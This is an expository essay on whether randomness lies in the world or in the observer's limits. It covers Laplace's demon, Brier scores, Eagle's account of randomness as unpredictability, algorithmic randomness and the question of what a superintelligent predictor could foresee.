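# Whether the world is random or only looks random to us, and what a superintelligence could predict

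## Uncertainty in the observer and uncertainty in the world

Randomness, in the everyday sense, is the lack of any pattern or cause by which someone could tell in advance how an event will turn out. Philosophers, physicists and statisticians have long disagreed about where it comes from. It may lie in the world, if nothing that exists beforehand settles the outcome, or in the observer, who lacks the facts, theory or computing power to see what settles it. A much more intelligent observer might overcome this ignorance, but could not know in advance an outcome that nothing settles.

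A card lying face down on a table already either is or isn't the seven of clubs. A player who hasn't seen it is right to give the seven of clubs a probability of 1 in 52, while a dealer who has peeked gives it 1 or 0. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing in *Scientific American* in 2024, makes the same point with a coin that he flips, looks at and covers with his hand. When asked for the probability of heads, most people hesitate but still say "50–50", although no randomness remains and they simply don't know the result.

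A single radioactive atom may have an even chance of decaying within the hour. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, which some physicists dispute, no fact about the atom settles whether it will decay, so no one could learn the outcome early by peeking, as they could with the card. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats radioactive decay as one of the best candidates for chance, meaning an objective probability that belongs to a process and not to anyone's state of knowledge.

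The player's uncertainty about the card is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what an observer does not know or cannot work out, even though the facts and laws determine the answer. Uncertainty is ontic if it would remain for a predictor who knew the complete present state of the world and all its laws. One event can involve both. Suppose a box that has lost its label holds one atom, of an isotope with a half-life of either an hour or a year. Finding the label would remove the epistemic part of the uncertainty about when the atom will decay. If the usual reading of quantum mechanics is right, the remaining uncertainty is ontic.

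### Why "aleatoric" does not mean "ontic"

Statisticians and engineers use "aleatoric" (or "aleatory"), from the Latin for dice, to describe whatever remains uncertain given the data and models in use. It does not mean the same as "ontic", though the two are easily confused. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. For example, engineers working out the load on a building class the wind as aleatory, as *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* does, and estimate its long-run statistics from past records. A gust still follows the laws of mechanics, but engineers call it aleatory because nobody designing a building is going to track the air.

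*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard introduction for machine learning, has the same gap between the two words. It gives the coin toss as the prototype of aleatoric uncertainty, which no further information can reduce, but makes an exception in brackets for Laplace's demon, the all-knowing predictor described below. If the demon could predict the toss, our uncertainty about it is epistemic in the sense used here. The paper contrasts the coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone might be at fifty-fifty about both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word.

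Hüllermeier and Waegeman also show that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric can depend on how the objects are measured. In their example, two classes of object overlap when a model describes each object by one measurement. The model cannot always tell the classes apart, and this uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Adding a second measurement separates the classes and removes the uncertainty. For this reason *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, avoids calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". A forecaster's claim that the remaining error is aleatoric therefore holds for a particular set of inputs and family of models, and is weak evidence that the outcome itself was undetermined.

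### Determinism, predictability and Laplace's demon

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes every later state, whether or not anyone can predict it. Predictability is what a given predictor can say in advance with its data, theory and computing power. For humans and other finite agents, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*.

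Randomness in the world and uncertainty in the observer can each occur without the other. A computer's random-number routine follows a fixed rule, yet people who don't know its starting value may be completely unable to guess its output. Half of any visible lump of radium reliably decays in about 1,600 years, even if each atom decays by pure chance.

People confuse the two ideas partly because the most famous statement of determinism describes a predictor. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers, not Laplace, called it a demon. He thought astronomy gave a feeble idea of it. The comet of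 1456 had terrified Europe as a sign from heaven, and three centuries later Alexis Clairaut calculated the date of its return. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves under laws as strict as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes it look different.

On this view, probability depends on what a person knows. In Laplace's example, one of three urns, A, B and C, is full of black balls and the other two are full of white ones. Someone is about to draw a ball from C. A person who doesn't know which urn holds the black balls gives a black ball a probability of 1/3. Someone who knows that A holds white balls gives it 1/2, and someone who knows that A and B both hold white balls is certain the ball will be black, though the contents of C are the same in all three cases.

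Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, separate the demon's gift into three powers:

- exact laws: the demon knows the true rule by which the system changes;
- exact state: it knows the true condition of the system at the start;
- unlimited computing: it can calculate the condition at any later time, from any start, arbitrarily fast.

If any of these is missing, a perfectly lawful world can look random. The exact state includes more than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that, because influences can arrive at the speed of light, determining what happens here over the next month requires the state of everything within a light-month. A description of the solar system alone would leave out starlight that has not yet reached it.

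Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices to show how predictions suffer without all of its powers. Both have unlimited computing power but can measure the starting state only roughly. The Senior Apprentice knows the exact laws, while the Freshman's law is slightly wrong. Both try to predict the density of fish in a simulated pond from week to week. The Freshman's formula for next week's density is never off by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each apprentice runs the same 1,024 possible starting values forward under his own law. Their forecasts agree fairly well after two weeks and after four, but small errors grow quickly in this pond, and by the eighth week the two sets of values hardly overlap. The Senior's forecast is broad but still a fair guide to the true density. The Freshman gives a high probability to densities that do not occur and a very low one to the true density.

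This example covers one pond from one starting value, but Frigg and colleagues argue mathematically that the problem is general. They conclude that a slightly wrong law hampers prediction more than a rough measurement does, because a predictor with a rough measurement can still give reliable probabilities if it has the right law.

Real predictors, unlike the two apprentices, have limited computing power. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, count this limit among the sources of apparent randomness, along with unknown rules and poor measurements. An observer with good measurements and the right equations may still find the calculation too hard.

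If the world is not deterministic, even the demon cannot predict every outcome with certainty. Frigg and colleagues remark that it would instead give perfect probability forecasts. Any uncertainty left in those forecasts would be ontic, meaning that it is in the world rather than in the observer.

### Measuring how much remains uncertain

Comparing predictors takes a score. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. If an event really has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

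q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The best forecast is therefore the true probability, and q(1 − q) is the lowest expected score anyone can reach without knowing more. For a fair coin that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while someone who forecasts 0.7 for heads can expect 0.29. For an event with probability 0.9, the lowest expected score is 0.09.

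Entropy measures the same thing in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, and Crutchfield and Feldman describe it as the average amount of memory needed to store the result. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the event with probability 0.9 has about 0.47. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proves that variance and entropy are each the smallest loss a forecaster can expect by his own beliefs. If the loss is the squared error, the minimum is the variance, which for a yes-or-no event is q(1 − q). If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, the minimum is the entropy.

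Now let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0, and let X stand for everything the forecaster knows. The best forecast is the probability of the event given X, and its expected squared error in that situation is the variance of Y given X. Averaging over all the situations the forecaster might face gives the formula on which the whole subject rests:

best expected Brier score = E[Var(Y | X)].

This is the irreducible error for a predictor with information X, and extra information never raises it. Suppose the forecaster also learns Z. The floor then falls by

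E[(P(Y = 1 | X, Z) − P(Y = 1 | X))²],

which is the average squared distance by which the news moves the best forecast. A square is never negative, so the floor either falls or stays put, and it stays put only when the news never changes the forecast. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves a general version for other kinds of forecast and score. If X is the complete state of the world and its laws, whatever is left of E[Var(Y | X)] is ontic uncertainty, and under determinism it is zero.

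The result holds on average, but a single case can become less certain as the facts come in. *JUCAL* gives the example of a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed at $10 million. It will almost certainly not sell, but learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue moves the probability of a sale towards one half. The result also concerns ideal forecasts. A learner with few past cases may do worse when given more measurements because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The formula also assumes that the forecaster can work out the probability given X. A predictor may hold information that settles the answer but lack the computing power to extract it, so its score stays above the floor.

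Suppose half the coins in a bag always land heads, half always land tails, and a faint mark on the rim shows which. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and puts it aside. Three people forecast the probability of heads for the same tosses, and they differ only in X, what they can see of the mark. The first misses the mark and can do no better than forecast 0.5 every time, which gives a score of 0.25 and one bit of uncertainty per toss. The second reads the mark, forecasts 1 or 0, is always right, and scores 0. The third reads the mark correctly four times in five, so the right forecasts are 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected score is 0.16.

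If the trick coins were replaced with coins that land purely by chance, the person who misses the marks would notice no difference in the results and would still score 0.25. That person therefore can't tell from a poor score alone which bag is on the table.

### What "superintelligence" means here

A superintelligence is a mind with far more cognitive power than any person, but bound by the laws of physics. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses a strong version, in which the mind has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power, memory and bandwidth, within those laws. It uses this version because any limit on such a mind also applies to anything less intelligent.

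This mind still falls short of the demon on all three powers. Heninger and Johnson note that every instrument has finite precision, every theory deserves trust only in the conditions where someone has tested it, and every numerical method has some error. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry goes further on the last point, saying that no intelligence that is part of a world like ours could have enough computing power to predict that world's actual future.

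Intelligence also helps more with some of these powers than with others. A better mind can find better laws in the same data and compute more with them, but it still has to measure the state of the world, and thinking harder can only get more out of the measurements it has. A superintelligence that could see the rim of the trick coins would score 0, though it might first have to work out what the mark meant. If it could not see the rim and had no other clue, it would score 0.25, like the person who missed the mark. With the coins that fall by pure chance, the superintelligence and the demon would both score 0.25, however good the superintelligence's instruments were.

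## Randomness defined relative to a predictor

A person who reads the mark on the rim of one of the trick coins can predict the toss with certainty, while a person who misses it can only guess. We would naturally call the toss random for the second person but not for the first. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) turns this thought into a definition, on which an event is random only relative to a predictor's abilities and the theory the predictor uses.

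Eagle, a philosopher, starts from how scientists use the word "random". Geneticists say that people mate at random with respect to blood group, and ecologists who model soil moisture treat rainfall as random. Neither group means that the laws of physics leave the outcome undetermined. In the statistician R. A. Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, a woman claims she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. The experimenter serves her eight cups, four of them with the milk first. The order has to be random to her but not to the experimenter, who must know which cup is which to interpret her answers.

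### Eagle's definition

The definition rests on what Eagle calls a prediction function, which depends on four things:

- the predictor, with its instruments and computing power;
- the theory that the predictor accepts;
- the present state of the system, as the predictor observes it;
- the time that will elapse before the event.

The output is a probability for each state the system could be in by then. Making a prediction means adopting these probabilities as one's own degrees of belief. The theory and the evidence have to make the probabilities reasonable, so someone who picks an outcome on a whim and feels sure of it has not made a prediction in this sense, even if the guess comes true.

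An event is unpredictable if the best available function gives it a probability below 1. This covers a great deal, including events that are 99% certain, so Eagle treats unpredictability as a matter of degree and keeps "random" for the far end of the scale. An event E is random for a predictor when

P(E | theory and present evidence) = P(E | theory).

An event is random for a predictor if nothing the predictor can observe changes the probability that its theory gives the event. A gambler whose theory gives heads a probability of 1/2 learns nothing about the next toss from earlier tosses, so the toss is random for that gambler. The toss would still be random if the coin were known to land heads 70% of the time, although heads would be the better bet. Weather can be random or not, depending on how far ahead the predictor looks. A fine day makes a fine tomorrow more likely, so tomorrow's weather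 isn't random, but today's weather doesn't help predict the weather on a particular day several months ahead.

If every outcome of a process is random in Eagle's sense, the predictor's observations never change the forecast, so they cannot improve the best expected Brier score. This is true for the person who doesn't notice the marks on the trick coins. For someone who reads the marks correctly four times in five, seeing one does change the forecast, so for them the toss is unpredictable but not random.

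Taken literally, the definition is very strict, since evidence that moved an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.501 would make the event non-random. Eagle's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give a graded version, in which a system is more unpredictable the less the obtainable evidence bears on what happens next.

### What limits a predictor

Eagle describes three kinds of constraint on prediction. The epistemic constraint is that predictors can observe a system only roughly. Someone with a thermometer and a pressure gauge cannot distinguish two states of a gas that differ only in the position of one molecule. Measuring a system also disturbs it. Eagle thinks practical limits, like the coarseness of our instruments, matter more than limits in principle. Creatures make predictions to act, so an account of predictability has to fit their actual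 abilities.

The computational constraint is that people can calculate at most what a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can, and they have finite lifespans, memory and patience. Someone could get around this by setting up the system itself in the right starting condition, letting it run and watching what it does. Eagle calls this "prediction by cheating" and rules it out because a prediction has to be a judgement based on theory.

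The pragmatic constraint comes from the choice of theory. Thermodynamics describes the temperature and pressure of a gas but not the position of any molecule, so those positions are unpredictable to anyone who uses only thermodynamics. A geneticist could perhaps find out why two particular fish mated, but finding out may not be worth the effort, and the theory of inheritance works well if the geneticist treats the mating as random. A predictor with far more computing power might find the detailed theory worth using, so this constraint also depends partly on the predictor's ability.

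### The chess player, the fungus and the god

The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested a hard case to Eagle. Someone regularly plays chess against a far stronger opponent and can foresee only the most obvious moves. The definition seems to make the other moves random, which can't be right, since the opponent chose each of them for a reason. Eagle gives three replies:

- The weaker player knows that the opponent reasons and plans, and so will never accept a theory on which the moves have nothing to do with the position on the board.
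- The predictor that matters is a community with shared theories, and not a single person. The opponent belongs to that community and can predict his own play, and the weaker player should defer to him.
- After the game the weaker player can study the moves and come to see the strategy behind them. No amount of study afterwards gives anyone more power to predict events that are truly random.

Because people can learn afterwards that something they judged random was not, Eagle concludes that randomness depends on the best theory suited to a community's capacities, whether or not anyone has found that theory yet. A player who judged the moves random during the game may have been reasonable, but was wrong.

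The appeal to planning seems the weakest of these replies, since knowing that someone has a plan doesn't by itself help anyone predict a move. The other two work only if somebody in the community understands the play, or could come to understand it. In a footnote, Eagle considers a rational deity who runs the world for motives that people could never grasp. Everything would then happen for a reason, yet it would be random according to the best theory available to people. He calls this "a genuine problem". His preferred answer is that if the deity's actions really are unpredictable, they are not purposive in the way the example needs. This is hard to accept, because whether a being acts for reasons should not depend on whether people can understand those reasons. A superintelligence whose plans were too complicated for any person to follow would raise the same problem.

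Eagle also compares predictors at the two extremes. Almost everything is random for a fungus, because it evolved to respond to its surroundings and not to anticipate them. Perhaps nothing is random for gods with the powers of Laplace's demon, though Eagle agrees that an indeterministic world would leave some events unpredictable even for them.

Eagle argues that these comparisons do not make randomness a matter of opinion, because it varies with a predictor's abilities, which are objective facts. Whether an event is random follows from the precision of the observations, the computing power and the theory. In the same way, whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching, but for each person it is a plain fact. Eagle is willing to call randomness "partially (inter-)subjective" and thinks the label matters little. Under the pragmatic constraint, however, a community's goals, which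 are less fixed than its abilities, also help determine which theory it uses. Two communities with the same instruments and computers could therefore differ over whether the fish mate at random. Eagle accepts this on the grounds that the right theory to use depends on context anyway.

### When a much better predictor joins the community

In the chess case, Eagle counted the opponent's expertise as the whole community's. By the same reasoning, if a new member can predict an event that no one else can, the event is no longer random for anyone in the community, though the event itself hasn't changed. If the newcomer can read the marks on the trick coins, the tosses stop being random even for people who can't see the marks. Those people can test the newcomer's forecasts against what happens, as Eagle says of such disagreements, so they don't have to take the newcomer's word for it.

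Whether such events were random before the newcomer arrived depends on why nobody could predict them. They were never random if the old community could have found and used the right theory but hadn't happened to find it, but they were random for that community if using the theory took abilities it lacked. Eagle allows that people may know of a deterministic theory that covers a phenomenon and still be correct to call it random, because they cannot use the theory.

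Which events are random therefore depends partly on what counts as a community's capacities. If they include every instrument and computer the community could ever build, far fewer events in a deterministic world will be random. If they include only what it has now, each improvement in its tools can shrink the class of random events. Eagle speaks of the parameters "typical" for creatures of a given kind, which doesn't settle the question for creatures whose tools keep improving. On either reading, a newcomer doesn't change whether an event is random if the event's probability would stay the same even for someone who knew the complete present state of the world.

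### Randomness in the sequence itself

Mathematicians have defined randomness without mentioning predictors' instruments or goals. They ask whether a sequence of results, such as a string of 0s and 1s, has any order in it. The best-known definitions are these:

- Richard von Mises: an infinite sequence is random if every outcome keeps the same long-run frequency in any subsequence that a gambler could select without using the results selected.
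- Per Martin-Löf: an infinite sequence is random if it passes every statistical test for randomness that an algorithm can carry out.
- Andrei Kolmogorov: a finite sequence is random if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the sequence itself.

The sequence 010101… fails on all three counts. A gambler who bets on every second digit always wins, a simple test detects the alternation, and a very short program can print any number of its digits. But fewer than one in a million sequences of a given length have a description more than 20 digits shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Claus-Peter Schnorr that Martin-Löf's definition and a refined version of Kolmogorov's pick out exactly the same infinite sequences.

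Under these definitions, whether a sequence is random doesn't depend on who is looking at it. A superintelligence might predict every digit of a random sequence without making it any less random. Anyone who owns a printed table of random digits can look up the next one. Similarly, the results of drawing and tossing trick coins may show no pattern, even though a person who reads the marks on the coins calls each toss correctly.

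The sequence definitions exclude only successful prediction from the sequence alone. *Predictability and Randomness* (Schubert 2024) makes this precise by considering predictors that assign probabilities to the opening stretch of a sequence. A predictor that gave probability p to the n binary digits that came up scores n + log₂ p. Treating the digits as fair coin tosses gives p = 1/2ⁿ and a score of 0, while a predictor that gave the right ten digits a probability of 1/4 would score 8. A sequence is unpredictable if this score stays sufficiently low for every computable predictor. This brings the sequence definitions closer to Eagle's, but the predictors have no coin to inspect and no limit on their computing time.

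Eagle has several objections to using these definitions for what scientists call random. Nobody sees an infinite sequence, and any finite run of data could be the start of a random sequence or of an orderly one. Experimenters need to put their teacups in random order, but no algorithm can produce a long Kolmogorov-random sequence on demand or check whether a given sequence is one. A single event, such as one mating, isn't a sequence. These are good reasons not to treat the definitions as an account of random processes, but the definitions are still useful for measuring disorder in the results of those processes.

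### Whether "random" means "by chance"

In ordinary speech, calling an event random often means that it happened by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests this thesis using Kolmogorov and Martin-Löf's sense of randomness, and finds that an event can happen by chance without being random and can be random without happening by chance.

Suppose a weighted coin has a 70% chance of landing heads on each toss. Every result happens by chance, but the sequence is not random, because long runs of heads are common and a good code can use them to shorten the record. The entropy is about 0.88 bits per toss, so 1,000 tosses take only about 880 binary digits to record. One could redefine randomness to allow for the weighting, but the entry objects that every sequence would then count as random under some set of chances.

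The baker's transformation, a mathematical model that works a little like kneading dough, produces randomness without chance. A point lies somewhere in a square. At each step the square stretches to twice its width and half its height, and the right half then moves on top of the left to make a square again. An observer records only whether the point is in the left or right half. If the point's horizontal position in binary is 0.1011…, the record runs right, left, right, right, because each step reveals the next digit. For almost every starting position these digits form a random sequence, even though the starting point and the rule determine all of them.

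Under Eagle's own definition, the weighted coin would be random, but the kneaded point would be random only over a long enough time. An observer who knew the first 20 digits could predict the first 20 entries in the record but could only guess the rest. But his definition doesn't match chance either. If someone draws balls blindly from an urn without putting them back, each draw but the last can be a matter of chance, yet the colours already drawn change the odds for the next one.

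Eagle also rejects the related idea that random events are those that no earlier state of the world determines. On that view, if quantum mechanics turned out to be deterministic, as some physicists hold, nothing would be random, and every scientist who had spoken of random mating or random sampling would have been wrong.

### Calude and Longo, and Eagle's critics

In *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability*, the mathematicians Calude and Longo (2015) defend a thesis close to Eagle's, that randomness is unpredictability relative to an intended theory and a way of measuring. In classical physics, they say, a random event has a cause that is too small to measure. This kind of randomness appears "at the interface between us and the world", rather than in the world or just in the observer. Better instruments would move this interface but not remove it, because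 a classical measurement always gives a range of values instead of an exact one.

Calude and Longo add that no sequence is random in an absolute sense. By van der Waerden's theorem, every infinite binary sequence contains the same digit repeated at equal intervals, for any chosen number of repetitions. The string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal intervals, but adding either a 0 or a 1 creates such a pattern. Complete disorder is therefore impossible, but this does not help a predictor, since in this example the pattern appears whichever digit comes next.

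Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2014) criticise Eagle more directly in *On the Unpredictability of Individual Quantum Measurement Outcomes*, objecting that he makes predictability relative to a particular theory. They argue that someone who doesn't know a better theory may be unable to tell whether an event is predictable, but that this doesn't change whether it is predictable in principle. In their own definition, a device extracts a finite amount of information from an experiment without disturbing it, and an algorithm then predicts 0 or 1 or withholds its prediction. A result is predictable if some such device and algorithm predict it correctly, would never be wrong however often the experiment was repeated, and would not withhold predictions for ever.

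Eagle has already answered part of this objection, since the best theory for a community may be one it hasn't discovered. The remaining disagreement is over whether the community's limits should count. Abbott and colleagues' definition is in one way more useful for asking what a superintelligence could predict, because it considers every physically possible device and every algorithm. But it counts only predictions that are certain. Someone who usually reads the marks on the trick coins correctly will forecast better than someone who misses them, but by this definition hasn't predicted any of the tosses. A follow-up paper, *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015), puts the observer's limits back into the model, partly because they are crucial for chaotic systems.

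Eagle notes in *Probability and Randomness*, a later handbook chapter, that his 2005 analysis covered only degrees of belief and did little to explain how random phenomena justify the probabilities people assign to them.

Ter Danielyan, in *Randomness is an unavoidably epistemic concept*, complains that Eagle doesn't specify what is unpredictable about a random event, to whom, or under what conditions. This is unfair, because the prediction function specifies all three. Ter Danielyan's more serious argument is about evidence. The output of a good pseudorandom generator passes the tests that observers apply to it, although a fixed rule produces every digit. Any series of events might come from such a rule, so only an omniscient being could be certain that a series is random in itself. Ter Danielyan infers that randomness is a concept about knowledge and not about reality. The premise is right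 for an observer who has only the results. The inference is weaker, because failing to rule out a hidden rule is no evidence that one exists, and observers may also learn about the process that produces the results.

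## The argument from the observer's limits

Ter Danielyan's step, from what observers can know to what randomness is, belongs to an old line of reasoning. It has three premises:

1. A process that follows fixed laws can look random to an observer with limited data, theory or computing power.
2. People are limited in all three.
3. Much that once looked random to people has proved lawful.

Writers have drawn three conclusions from these premises, often without separating them:

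- Looking random to us is weak evidence of chance.
- There is no chance in the world.
- A superior intellect could predict what we cannot.

The premises support the claim about weak evidence, but they don't show that chance is absent. Nor do they show that a superior intellect would predict better, unless intelligence removes the limit that stops us.

### How good the premises are

Mathematicians have proved that a lawful process can look completely random. Suppes (1993), in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, describes a case that uses only Newton's law of gravity. Two equal masses orbit each other, and a third body, too light to disturb them, moves up and down a straight line through the midpoint between them. An observer notes how many whole units of time pass between one crossing of the orbital plane and the next. If the orbits are slightly elongated, any sequence of sufficiently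 large whole numbers will occur for some starting condition. If one number stands for heads and another for tails, every possible record of coin tosses matches some motion of the third body, and the same is true of the entire text of the Library of Congress if each letter has its own number.

The same could be true of a whole world. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, imagines a world with simple laws and a starting state that a few thousand binary digits could describe. Any record of a million coin tosses there would have a description far shorter than the record itself, but an observer with limited computing power would never discover this. The example depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about hard computations, and Shen presents it only as a possibility we shouldn't exclude.

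The premise that people are limited needs no defence. The historical premise rests on cases like Laplace's comets, where something that looked random turned out to follow a law, but the list of such cases is biased. Investigators can add a process to the list when they find its law, but they can't prove that a process has no law by failing to find one. The list would therefore keep growing even if some processes were random. It is good evidence that people often mistake law for chance, but much weaker evidence that everything that looks random follows a law.

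### Why looking random is weak evidence

Suppose someone thinks a process equally likely to be chancy or lawful, and then finds that it looks random. A chancy process would almost certainly look random. Let r be the fraction of lawful processes of this kind that would also look random to this observer. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the process is chancy rises from 1/2 to

1/(1 + r).

If r is 0.9, the new probability is about 53%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. If r is 0.1, it is 91%.

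The possibility that a lawful process could look random only makes r greater than zero, but our limits and our record of mistakes make it large. Apparent randomness is therefore weak evidence of chance for a casual observer of something complicated, like the weather, and stronger evidence for a physicist who has studied a simple device for years with good instruments. Even when r is 1, the probability of chance stays at 1/2, so apparent randomness never counts against chance.

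### Why it does not follow that there is no chance

We would be wrong to conclude from our own limits that nothing happens by chance. A short-sighted man sees blurred outlines everywhere, so he can learn little about a cloud's edge from the blur he sees around it, and he would be wrong to conclude that the edge is sharp.

The best-known writers who denied chance did not infer its absence from the observer's limits. Spinoza held in the *Ethics* (1677) that people call things contingent only because of a defect in their knowledge, but he had already argued that everything follows necessarily from God's nature. Hume wrote in 1748 that there is "no such thing as Chance in the world" and that our ignorance of causes affects our beliefs as chance would. He assumed the absence of chance and went on to discuss belief. If every event has a cause that fully determines it, there is no chance, whatever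 the observer's limits. Those limits explain why such a world would still look random.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating something in one's own mind as a property of the world. In *Probability is in the Mind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, applies the idea to a coin he knows is biased, though he doesn't know which way. A frequentist, who identifies probability with long-run frequency, refuses to give heads a probability of 0.5, since that is the one value a biased coin can't have. A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, gives it 0.5 because he has no more reason to expect heads than tails. Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesian. He then imagines a machine that flips a coin and gets heads half the time, and a robot that watches it and predicts each flip with 90% accuracy. He argues that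 heads has no "real probability", because the robot and a human spectator have different information.

Yudkowsky is right that both forecasts depend on information. But the robot would make the same forecasts if its remaining errors came from real chance inside the machine. One commenter on the post objects that probability based on ignorance doesn't rule out other kinds. Philosophers have long distinguished degrees of belief from chances in the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle of David Lewis's under which the two can match. Roughly, someone who knows that the chance of an outcome is 2/3, and has no better information, should believe in the outcome to degree 2/3.

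A more careful recent version of the case against chance is *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (2025), by Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni. It relies on a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone is about to see a long series of red and blue marbles, and thinks that the order of the colours makes no difference, so that red, blue, red is as likely as blue, red, red. De Finetti proved that if the series could go on for ever, the probability this person gives to any particular order of k reds and n − k blues must have the form

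∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

These are exactly the beliefs of someone who thinks that red has a fixed but unknown chance θ, and whose confidence in its possible values follows the distribution μ. If μ is uniform, the sequence red, blue, red has probability 1/12, and after seeing it the person should give red a probability of 3/5 on the next draw. But someone can hold these beliefs, and learn from the marbles in this way, without believing that θ exists.

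Herrmann and colleagues conclude that statistics can do without chances, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. They lean towards thinking there are none, but in the comments they agree that the theorem doesn't rule chances out and that quantum mechanics gives some evidence for them.

A successful theory with probabilities in its basic laws would be better evidence for chance than the way events look. The Stanford entry treats quantum mechanics as evidence of this kind, partly because Bell's theorem restricts the hidden facts that could determine a measurement's result in advance. It also notes that some versions of the theory have no chance in their basic laws. The dispute between the versions is about physics, and our limits as observers don't settle it.

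### When the world really is chancy

The argument applies both to a deterministic world and to one with real chance in it, though people usually picture only the first. Limited observers would see randomness in either world. Even in the world with chance, most of the randomness they saw might come from their own limits.

Suppose each trick coin from the bag lands as its mark indicates 95% of the time, and the other 5% is pure chance. Someone who misses the marks still scores 0.25. Someone who reads them perfectly scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and nobody can do better. So about four-fifths of the uncertainty of the person who misses the marks is epistemic. If the coins then became perfectly reliable, the chance would disappear but this person would notice no difference, so their earlier belief that chance was involved was right only by luck.

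In general, an observer's best expected score is the sum of an ontic part, which is the score Laplace's demon would get, and an epistemic part, which the demon's knowledge would remove. We can't tell from a poor score alone how much each part contributes.

The proportions can also change with time. A commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues gives the example of a gas. Over very short times, most of the uncertainty about the gas might come from the observer's ignorance, but over longer times quantum effects would leave even Laplace's demon uncertain.

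### What a superior intellect needs besides intelligence

Much better prediction can be possible even when chance exists. With the unreliable coins, for example, a better observer can cut the score from 0.25 to 0.0475. But a world without chance wouldn't necessarily allow better prediction. In the baker's transformation, the kneading model, each step reveals one more digit of the starting position. Predicting a million entries therefore takes a million digits, which neither the rule nor any amount of calculation supplies. Shen, who discusses a one-dimensional version, points out that a simple law can't create that much disorder, so the disorder must already have been in the starting state.

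The conclusion that a superior intellect could predict what we cannot therefore needs a fourth premise, that greater intelligence would remove the limit in question. This was true of comets, because astronomers had mostly lacked the theory and the calculations. It is only partly true of Yudkowsky's robot, which has "extra-sensitive eyes" as well as a good grasp of physics. If the robot gives each of its calls a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.09 against the spectator's 0.25, but a mind that understood the physics as well as the robot and saw only what the spectator saw might do no better than 0.25.

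### Whether observations can tell law from chance

Suppes raises a difficulty for the premise that much has "proved lawful". By a theorem of the mathematician Donald Ornstein, some processes fit a deterministic model from classical mechanics and a chancy model equally well, no matter how many observations anyone makes. Suppes's example is a billiard ball on a table with a rounded obstacle. *Statistical properties of chaotic systems* (Ornstein and Weiss, 1991) surveys the mathematics behind such results. A thesis, *Statistical properties of deterministic Bernoulli flows*, compares the chancy model to a computer with a roulette wheel. Suppes concludes that no observation could refute determinists or their opponents, and that any general claim about which kind of universe we live in goes far beyond the evidence.

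The philosopher Charlotte Werndl also uses the baker's transformation in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, but her observer sees only which cell of a four-by-four grid contains the moving point. From any cell the point can go to just two cells, each with probability 1/2, and knowing its earlier cells doesn't change these odds. A machine that moved a counter between the same cells at random, with the same odds, would produce each sequence of observations with the same probability as the baker's transformation does.

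Werndl's earlier paper *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009) shows that such matches exist in both directions. Many deterministic systems have an indeterministic equivalent, and every indeterministic process of the standard mathematical kind has a deterministic one. The general recipe for the deterministic equivalent is somewhat artificial, because it treats the complete list of outcomes, past and future, as the system's present state, and its "law" just moves along the list. But for processes in which the next outcome depends only on the present one, like the counter on the grid, Werndl finds equivalents that obey Newton's laws.

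John Winnie replied to Suppes in 1998 that observers can look more closely. If they keep finding smaller cells inside the old ones, each new set of observations still fits some probabilistic model, but the series gives them good reason to believe in determinism. In the baker's transformation, an observer who divides the square into eight columns instead of four knows which of the two original cells will come next. If the process consisted only of the counter's random moves, there would be no smaller cells to find.

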